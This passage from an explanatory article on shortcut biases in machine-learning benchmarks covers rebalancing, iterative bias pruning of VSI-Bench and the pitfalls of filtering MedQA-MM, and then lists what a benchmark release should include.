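A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, since a stricter threshold can make almost any test harder. Lavertu and colleagues recommend measuring how closely the items in real use resemble the training data, then choosing a threshold that makes the test items resemble it about as closely. They did not check their scores against peptides from real use, so the claim that Refnd's estimates are more realistic is plausible but unproven.

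### Rebalancing and pruning

If a pattern remains after the other remedies, a researcher can change which cases the benchmark contains. Varoquaux describes a study that predicted people's ages from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, which affects the images, so a model could have estimated age from movement. The researchers therefore tested the model on a subset of people in which age and movement were uncorrelated.

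He warns against restricting the training data in a similar way. Training only on people who moved by a certain amount would leave fewer examples, and the resulting model would easily make mistakes on anyone who moved more or less.

Pruning removes the cases with the strongest shortcuts. Brown and colleagues propose a procedure called Iterative Bias Pruning, which uses the bias scores from their Test-set Stress-Test:

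1. Score each question by how easily a trained baseline can answer it without the image or video.
2. Remove a small batch of the most biased questions.
3. Train the baseline again on the remaining questions and calculate new scores.
4. Stop after removing a set number of questions, or when no score is above a chosen threshold.

The repeated scoring is necessary because removing questions changes the patterns in the rest. If "2" is the most common answer to counting questions, removing many of the questions with that answer could make "3" the most common, and the baseline would then learn to guess "3".

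Brown and colleagues applied the procedure to VSI-Bench, the test of spatial questions about videos. By their count, it removed 937 of 3,056 questions, including 36.8% of the counting questions but only 26.2% of those about the order in which objects appear. The table shows the scores of LLaVA-Video-7B before and after it trained on 10,000 new questions of the same kind.

| Test and input | Before training | After training |
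|---|---|---|
| Original, with video | 36.7 | 57.1 |
| Original, without video | 25.9 | 44.7 |
| Pruned, with video | 31.3 | 48.7 |
| Pruned, without video | 20.3 | 32.0 |

After training, access to the video raised the score by 16.6 points on the pruned test, compared with 12.4 on the original. Pruning therefore made the score depend more on the video. It did not remove every shortcut, because training still raised the no-video score by 11.7 points.

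If the scores are simple averages over the questions, the table also shows how the model did on the questions that Brown and colleagues removed. After training, seeing the video raised its score on them only from about 73 to 76. Before training, the video added about ten points on these questions, almost as much as on the others, so they were a reasonable test of vision for a model that had not yet learned the shortcuts.

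Pruning also changes the mix of objects in the benchmark. Questions about the size of dishwashers, which hardly varies, had some of the highest bias scores, while questions about ceiling lights, whose size varies widely, had low ones. A pruned test therefore has fewer ordinary objects than a real home. It may better show whether a model uses the video, but it is a worse estimate of how often the model would be right about the objects people own.

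Heavy pruning can create a new bias. Wang and colleagues built MedQA-MM, a benchmark of medical questions about images, by filtering out or repairing questions with shortcuts, which left 1,000 of the 4,432 candidates (22.6%). Models that received only the text were right 5.21% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time on MedThinkVQA, one of the benchmark's three sources.

A score so far below chance suggests that the text of the remaining questions tends to point to a wrong answer. A model could then score higher by avoiding the option that the text makes most likely. The other results are consistent with this, since accuracy fell from 28.47% with the image and answer options to 26.59% when models also received the question text.

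Selecting difficult questions can also bring in faulty ones. When Wang and colleagues examined 70 wrong answers on MedQA-MM, they attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or its data.

They prefer repairing a question to deleting it when the repair is safe, since good medical questions are scarce. But repair does not always work. Human reviewers judged 142 of 150 reworded sets of answer options medically valid, and the team could directly repair only 15 of 65 questions with a high risk that text in the image gave away the answer. Brown and colleagues add that rewriting questions or rebalancing answers may introduce new biases that nobody has measured.

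### What a release should contain

A benchmark's creators should explain in its release how the identifiers were assigned, because outsiders may never be able to work this out. For a generated benchmark, the explanation should include the program, its random seeds and the order in which it drew answers and identifiers. For collected data, it should include who issued the identifiers and when, which sources the creators merged, and how common each answer is in each source.

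The release should also give baseline scores next to the chance rate. The most direct baseline uses only the identifier, and its description should list the encodings and classifiers the creators tried. Vangala and colleagues recommend a baseline that uses only file properties, which takes minutes to run and would have exposed the problem in the brain-tumour data. For questions about images, Wang and colleagues recommend reporting scores for the options alone and for the question without the image, along with any known shortcuts that remain.

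Finally, the release should include a version without the identifiers, with the same split and cases, so that developers can train on both and measure how much the identifiers raise the score. If the task needs identifiers, the creators can instead provide a program that draws new ones for each run. Other researchers need group keys for group-wise splits, so the keys belong in a separate file that models never receive. The creators should draw these keys at random instead of numbering patients in order of arrival, or the file will contain the same leak they just removed.
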